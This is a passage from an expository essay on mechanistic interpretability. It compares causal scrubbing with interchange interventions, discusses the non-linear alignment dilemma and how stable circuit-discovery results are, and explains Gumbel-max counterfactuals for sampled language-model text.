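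Causal scrubbing also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with known structure. They found that it could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, though they also describe limitations.

### Matching an algorithm case by case

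The other main test of a whole explanation comes from the theory of causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this theory as a common foundation for interpretability, covering activation patching, mediation analysis and causal scrubbing. They treat both the network and the proposed explanation as deterministic causal models, and write that they "do not incorporate probability into the picture".

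The explanation is an algorithm with its own variables, and the researcher pairs each variable with a component. An interchange intervention patches the component H in a run on a base input x, using its activation from a source input x′, and makes the same change to the paired variable V in the algorithm. The two outputs should match:

Network(x, H ← H(x′)) = Algorithm(x, V ← V(x′)).

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs (x, x′) for which they do.

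Verb agreement again provides a small example, with invented figures. The algorithm has one variable, the subject's number, and outputs "is" for singular and "are" for plural. The researcher pairs this variable with an attention head. The logit difference is the head's contribution plus that of the rest of the network, and a positive value means "is".

| Base prompt (rest of the network) | Head from "manager" (+3) | Head from "child" (+1) | Head from "managers" (−3) | Head from "children" (−1) |
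|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager (−2) | 1 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| The child (+2) | 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| The managers (+2) | 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| The children (−2) | 1 | −1 | −5 | −3 |

Without any swap, the network is right on all four prompts. According to the algorithm, the first two columns should be positive and the last two negative. Four of the 16 cells don't fit this pattern, two in the "child" column and two in the "children" column, so the accuracy is 75 per cent.

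To scrub the same hypothesis while leaving the rest of the network alone, the experimenter swaps the head's activation only between prompts with the same number, which uses half of the table. The logit difference is 1 or −1 on "The manager" and 5 or 3 on "The child". The plural prompts give the same four figures in favour of "are". The average in favour of the right verb is 2, the same as in the original network, although a quarter of the answers are now wrong.

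With the usual logarithmic loss, the recovered performance for the same runs is 76 per cent. This loss penalises a wrong answer more than it rewards extra confidence in a right one, so the errors no longer cancel. Whether causal scrubbing detects the problem here therefore depends on the measure.

### Opposite effects that cancel

In other cases, no choice of loss helps. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half. The rest of the network always contributes 1.

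| Prompts | Component | Original | With the component from a random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +2 | 3 (right) | 3 or −1 |
| Second half | −2 | −1 (wrong) | 3 or −1 |

The component determines which prompts the network gets right. To test the hypothesis that it does not matter, causal scrubbing replaces its activation with one from a random prompt. Half of the runs still give a logit difference of 3 and half give −1. The average is still 1, the accuracy is still 50 per cent, and any loss that depends only on the logit difference has the same average as before, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

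A test that compares outputs case by case rejects the hypothesis that the component does not matter. If the hypothesis were true, swapping the component between two prompts would leave every answer unchanged, but the answer changes whenever the prompts come from different halves. The interchange accuracy is 50 per cent.

Hesslow's objection to Suppes has the same pattern. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 for women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill, 2 in 1,000 for those on the pill, and 3 in 1,000 for those who become pregnant. (These figures are also invented.) If half of all women would become pregnant without the pill, it lowers their risk from 3 to 2 in 1,000 and raises the other women's from 1 to 2. The average risk is 2 in 1,000 with or without the pill, so the pill does not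 raise the probability of thrombosis, although it causes some cases and prevents others.

The two groups are easier to find for the component than for the pill. Nobody can tell for certain which women on the pill would otherwise have become pregnant, but a researcher can run every prompt with and without the swap and see that the effect is −4 on some prompts and +4 on others. As with the XOR network, a follower of Dawid can find the effect without counterfactuals by considering the prompts separately.

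Comparing averages is still useful because part of a network's output may be noise unrelated to the behaviour under study, and a test that required every output to match would reject any explanation that left the noise out. If the aim is to explain why a network performs as well as it does, the component above contributes nothing, since it helps as often as it harms. It still has an effect on individual prompts, and reporting the average size of that effect, here 2, alongside the average loss would show this.

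### Other differences between the two tests

Causal scrubbing makes only those swaps that leave every feature in the hypothesis unchanged. It never puts a plural activation into a singular run to see whether the verb changes. A hypothesis that every component carries the entire input passes automatically, because it permits no swaps between different inputs. An interchange test also requires the output to change whenever the algorithm's output does, which is closer to Lewis's condition that without the cause there would have been no effect.

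In another respect, causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary interchange intervention. Suppose one head feeds the output both directly and through a later head. An ordinary interchange intervention gives the first head a single value, which both routes share. Causal scrubbing gives each route its own copy of the head and can fill the two copies with activations from different prompts. This can expose a dependence between the routes that is missing from the hypothesis. However, the test can require a lot of computation, because the number of routes through a network can grow exponentially with its depth.

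Both tests usually check only the final output, so either can accept an explanation with invented intermediate steps if those steps do not affect the output. For example, causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis that H1 and H3 in the copy network both carry the input and both matter, because replacing H3's activation with one from an agreeing input does not change the output. Each test accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

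### Can any network match any algorithm?

In the verb example, the algorithm's variable corresponded to a single head. More often, researchers have to search for the variable among combinations of neurons. They apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap part of the result, and reverse the function to get activations the network can use. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed MLP direction in GPT-2, restricts this map to linear functions.

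Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm matches any network perfectly under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
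- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate what the algorithm would do with that input. If some activation in the layer leads to each output, the map can then supply an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. They concede that the third may fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

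The last assumption limits the theorem to networks and algorithms that already agree on ordinary inputs, so the theorem does not imply that a network that adds can be matched to an algorithm that multiplies. But it leaves undetermined how the network gets from input to output, which is what an interpretability researcher wants to know.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. The first task was to judge whether two pairs of items match, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain unequal ones. Earlier work with linear maps had found that a small network's intermediate judgements about each pair were harder to locate in its third layer. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and this apparent difference between layers disappeared. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

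The second was the indirect object task, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched untrained models of every size to the algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy. A model with random weights has not learned to find an indirect object, so the map must have supplied that ability.

A defender of causal abstraction could restrict the map to linear functions, for which the proof does not work. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests that they reflect something the model does. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they cannot justify it formally, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The restriction also assumes that networks encode features linearly, and there is evidence that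 some features are encoded nonlinearly.

The other reply is to require the map to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The maps in the main experiments did work on held-out test sentences, so ordinary held-out data is too weak a test. The test has to vary whatever the map could have memorised, as Makelov and colleagues did when they tried their directions on new names and templates.

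The theorem is no reason to prefer probabilities to counterfactuals. Each patched run still shows what the output would have been had that part of the transformed activation been different, and a misleading map yields averages over such runs just as easily. The difficulty is choosing which quantity to intervene on. Causal scrubbing leaves researchers a similar freedom, because they may rewrite the network's computation in any equivalent form before testing a hypothesis about it.

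### How much a score depends on the prompts and the method

Even researchers who agree on which components to test may get different scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the network,
- whether to intervene on components or on the connections between them,
- what value to insert,
- at which tokens,
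- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

By this classification, Vig and colleagues inserted activations from other prompts into the circuit at every token, while Wang and colleagues inserted averages into everything outside their circuit at specific tokens. Their scores therefore measure different things, even though both groups were looking for the heads behind a behaviour in GPT-2 small.

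Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of corrupting each connection in GPT-2 small for individual pairs of prompts. Across these pairs, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. They concluded that the effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

As before, the randomness comes only from the choice of prompts. The variation is milder than for the component that adds and subtracts 2, where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the effect will usually have the same sign on most prompts. But with a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so part of the variation in published scores comes from the approximation.

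Small differences in the scores can become large differences in the circuit, because researchers keep the connections that score highly and discard the rest. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 samples with replacement from each dataset and used each sample to find a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of 20 connections with that index would share about 14. Circuits were more stable when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799), though they did not try paraphrases on the subject-verb task.

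Changing the method could have a larger effect. On the indirect object task in a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, one setting gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.071. But both circuits were tiny, one with nine connections and the other with six, and they shared only one. Neither reproduced the model well, as their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69 per cent of prompts. The low overlap is a good reason to distrust both circuits, but weak evidence that two adequate explanations of the same behaviour can differ this much.

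Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also advise varying the corruption strength, because they found different components at different strengths.

Better approximations may remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method whose circuits are at least as stable under resampling as those from the gradient method Méloux and colleagues mainly used, and reproduce the model's behaviour about as well. But it also finds that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so it searches for a circuit in each template separately. When two templates use different circuits, an average over both may describe neither, and adding more prompts will not fix this.

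## Sampled text: when the same intervention could have gone either way

The experiments so far have mostly measured logits and probabilities, which a network computes deterministically. A chatbot that draws its tokens at random from those probabilities can give different answers to the same prompt, with or without a patch.

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", and patching one head lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.3. A researcher can use two forward passes to measure how the patch changes the distribution of answers. But if she has a transcript in which the unpatched model said "yes", the two probabilities do not determine whether the patched model would have said "no" instead.

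### What the two probabilities leave open

Let s be the probability that the model says "yes" both with and without the patch. The rest of the table follows from the totals.

| | Patched: yes | Patched: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched: yes | s | 0.6 − s | 0.6 |
| Unpatched: no | 0.3 − s | 0.1 + s | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

No probability can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 0.3. Given that the unpatched model said "yes", the probability that the patched model would have said "no" is (0.6 − s)/0.6. This is 0.5 if s is 0.3, and 1 if s is 0. If the two draws are independent, s is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the answer is 0.7. In general, if a patch changes the probability of an answer from p to q, the probability that a recorded answer would have been different lies between

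1 − min(p, q)/p and 1 − max(0, p + q − 1)/p.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) classifies causal questions by whether they need only the separate distribution of outcomes under each treatment, or also the joint distribution of outcomes across treatments. The question about the transcript needs the joint distribution because its answer is what statisticians call the probability of necessity. This quantity formalises the legal test of whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act.

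Wu and Wang illustrate the difference with two groups of patients. In both, 40 per cent would survive without treatment and 60 per cent with it. In one group, the treatment saves 20 per cent of patients and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50 per cent and kills 30 per cent. A randomised trial gives the same result for both groups, because it measures only the survival rates with and without treatment.

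The same table would apply to a deterministic model that says "yes" on 600 of 1,000 prompts without the patch and on 300 with it. Between 300 and 600 of the original "yes" prompts must then have switched to "no", and the researcher could count them. When the model samples its answer to a single prompt, there are no switched prompts to count, and running it a million times would only estimate the probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, which she already has exactly.

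The definition of Reichenbach and Suppes still fails when the output is sampled at random, because the prompt screens the head off from the answer.

### Sampling with Gumbel noise

Saying more about the transcript requires specifying how the sampler uses randomness. Much of the research on this question uses the Gumbel-max method.

1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability. (The logits work equally well, since they differ from these values by the same constant for every token.)
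2. For each token, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate the noise g = −ln(−ln u), which follows a Gumbel distribution.
3. Add the noise to the token's log-probability.
4. Output the token with the largest sum.

This method selects each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. The noise can also be stored and reused after a patch. Suppose the noise is 0.20 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no".

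| | Log-probability | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched: yes | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| Unpatched: no | −0.92 | 0.30 | −0.62 |
| Patched: yes | −1.20 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Patched: no | −0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

With the same noise, the unpatched model outputs "yes" and the patched model outputs "no". Reusing the noise therefore defines what the model would have output if it had been patched.

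The output depends on the noise for "no" minus the noise for "yes". The unpatched model outputs "yes" when this difference is below 0.41, and the patched model does so when it is below −0.85. Any noise that makes the patched model output "yes" also makes the unpatched model output "yes", so s is 0.3. The probability that a recorded "yes" would have been "no" with the patch is 0.5, the lowest value consistent with the table.

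### Why Oberst and Sontag proposed it

The idea of using this method for counterfactuals came from medicine. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, wanted to compare what happened to individual patients with what would have happened under a treatment policy a computer had learned. They first used an example with four possible outcomes to show that knowing every probability is not enough to make this comparison.

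| Outcome | Probability under the actual treatment | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A simple sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and picks the outcome whose segment contains a random number. Suppose that outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same number, the alternative treatment would have led to outcome 3 if the sampler lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The patient's outcome under the alternative treatment is therefore certain once the order is fixed, but it depends on that order, which has no effect on any probability.

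Outcome 3 is also strange, because the alternative treatment makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag therefore proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, an outcome may change from i to j only if the intervention multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. They proved that the Gumbel-max method satisfies it. With only two outcomes, the condition rules out changes in one direction, which is why the example gives 0.5.

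They tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. The learned policy was worse than the one that had produced the data, but standard estimates rated it as better, and the counterfactual estimates were equally optimistic on average. But the counterfactuals also identified the 10 per cent of patients who had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the learned policy. In one of these cases, the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the model's data did not include glucose. The counterfactuals were useful for choosing which cases to review, even though nobody should have believed their predictions about those patients.

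### Counterfactual text from language models

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, applied the method to changes inside a language model. They point out that the sampling mechanism doesn't affect the answers to questions about interventions, but that one must specify the mechanism to answer what a given text would have been.

Researchers usually have no record of the noise behind a text, so they infer it. For each token in the text, they draw a value for the winning sum of logit and noise, then draw lower sums for every other token in the vocabulary. Subtracting the logits gives noise that could have produced the text. They then run the altered model with that noise, drawing new noise if its text is longer than the original. Different draws of the noise can give different counterfactual texts, so even with the sampling method settled,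 the answer for a recorded text is generally a probability.

They began with changes that should not affect most text. For example, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, and another edit moved koalas to New Zealand. They generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, then produced a counterfactual version of each. The edit distance, which measures how much of one text has to change to match the other, was 10 to 15 per cent for both edits. These were the most precise of the interventions they tried, which also included steering and instruction tuning.

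They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6 per cent mentioned Rome and 45.4 per cent still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

The share of sentences that still mentioned Paris is computed from pairs of texts, so it depends on how the two draws in each pair are linked. In the yes-or-no example, Gumbel noise keeps as many answers unchanged as any method could. Another sampler might therefore have changed more of the 75 sentences from Paris to Rome, even with the same edit and the same probabilities. Sampling from the edited model in the usual way shows how often it says "Rome" on these prompts.

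Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, changed words rather than network components, and stored the state of the random number generator at each token so that they didn't have to infer the noise. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and reused the noise, the story stayed the same for several lines, and then Maeve used the island's wish to bring back her lost love. Across 4,000 altered answers from two models, the text after the change was closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise.

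Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. Llama 3 generated records of fictional people, and the researchers changed each person's sex and regenerated what followed. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose, although the original incomes of men and women had the same median. The researchers correctly conclude that the original incomes alone would not have revealed the effect. But changing the sex and drawing fresh samples would also reveal an effect on average income, without any claim about what a particular record would have been.

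Such a comparison can still need fewer samples if it reuses noise, because less of the difference between the two sets of samples is due to chance. The expected difference in averages is the same however one pairs the draws, so a follower of Dawid can reuse noise for this purpose without accepting counterfactuals.

### Does the random seed settle the question?

A computer's random numbers usually come from a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed. One could therefore argue that the seed is part of the system and that the whole system is deterministic. To find out what text the model would have produced with the patch, the researcher reruns the model with the patch and the same seed.

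This gives a definite and correct answer about that system, but the answer depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the sampler uses one random number U for each token, as in the medical example, and "yes" comes first in its list. It then picks "yes" when U is below 0.6 without the patch and below 0.3 with it. If U is 0.2, it picks "yes" in both cases.

Another sampler might sort the tokens from most to least probable, which makes it easier to discard unlikely ones. Without the patch, "yes" still comes first and covers the numbers below 0.6. With the patch, "no" comes first and covers the numbers below 0.7. The patch therefore changes the answer from "yes" to "no" for every U below 0.6, such as 0.2.

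| Sampler | Probability of "yes" without and with the patch | Probability that a recorded "yes" would have been "no" |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers for the patched run | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Same U, fixed order | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Same U, most probable token first | 0.6, 0.3 | 1 |

The network, the prompt and the patch are the same in every row. Rerunning with the same seed therefore tests the head and the sampler together, so the result can't be attributed to the head alone. A forward pass doesn't have this problem, because if two programs calculate the same logits from every possible activation of the head, a patch will always have the same effect in both.

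Chatzi and colleagues found the same dependence in practice. When they replaced Gumbel noise with a sampler that uses one random number and a fixed order of tokens, the counterfactual texts differed more from the originals, though still less than with fresh noise. They also note that restoring the seed is not enough when the altered input has a different number of tokens, so they store the generator's state at each position. Matching the noise by position is another choice. If the altered model adds a word early in its answer, every later word gets noise that originally went with a different word.

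### Reasons to prefer one sampler

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a uniqueness theorem. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to every logit, picks the largest sum, and reproduces the network's probabilities over more than two tokens, the noise must be Gumbel. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced this kind of model in 1927 to describe human choices. Ravfogel and colleagues say they use it mainly because of precedent, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible. The theorem does not show that a particular chatbot samples this way.

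Counterfactual stability does not require Gumbel noise either. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 before a patch, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after it. If the model originally sampled A, reusing the Gumbel noise changes the token with probability 0.27. Linking the two draws so that A is kept as often as the probabilities allow lowers this probability to 0.2. Both methods satisfy counterfactual stability because A can change only to B.

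*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) drops stability as the criterion and instead trains the mechanism to minimise the variance of the estimated effects. This makes sense for estimating an effect efficiently, but it gives no reason to believe the result about a single case. Chatzi and colleagues report a criticism of stability by Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that whether it is appropriate depends on the application and show that it can permit some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

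*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely generated student writing resembles a reference text. This use doesn't require knowing what the student or the model would really have written.

### Judging a single answer without linking two draws

One can also look for the causes of a single answer without asking what the other draw would have been. In *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, Fenton-Glynn (2016) does this by testing whether the candidate cause raised the probability of what happened, while holding suitable other variables at their actual values. This is the same account that correctly counted Suzy's throw as a cause of the broken bottle.

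The yes-or-no example has nothing else to hold fixed. The head's actual activation gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the model output "yes", so the activation counts as a cause. This verdict is the same for every sampler in the table. A backup head would not change the verdict, because under this account we hold the backup inactive, just as we hold fixed that Billy doesn't throw.

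On this verdict, the head counts as a cause of every recorded "yes", including those that would have stayed "yes" if the head were removed and the same Gumbel noise reused. The verdict therefore does not establish whether the model would have said "no" without the head. Someone who thinks the draw is pure chance can reply that there is no further fact about which answers would have been different without the head. Someone who has the seed will disagree, but must then accept that this fact depends partly on the sampler.

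### What a researcher can claim about a recorded answer

The distribution is enough to support most claims about what a component does. A researcher can say that a head doubles the probability of "yes" on a prompt, that removing it lowers the refusal rate over a set of prompts, or that it raised the chance of an answer the model actually gave.

The distribution also supports some claims about what would have happened. If a patch lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.01, at least 98 per cent of recorded "yes" answers would have been "no", whatever the sampler. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the outcome is certain, and in the original example the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

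Long texts are another favourable case. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of each token in a 25-token answer by a tenth, given the tokens before it. The patched model is then 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent, as likely to produce that exact text. By the same formula, the probability that the text would have differed somewhere is at least 93 per cent. But the difference might be a single comma, and whether a refusal would still have been a refusal can be just as uncertain as in the yes-or-no example.

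Unless the bounds happen to be narrow, the distribution alone cannot show that one recorded answer would not have occurred without a component, or what share of a chatbot's harmful answers would have been harmless without it. People face such questions when they assign responsibility for an outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes how to use Gumbel-max models for this purpose when several agents act under uncertainty. A researcher who does the same for a component should state which sampler she assumes and report the bounds alongside the result. To study a deployed chatbot, she would also need the developer to have recorded the state of the random number generator with each answer.
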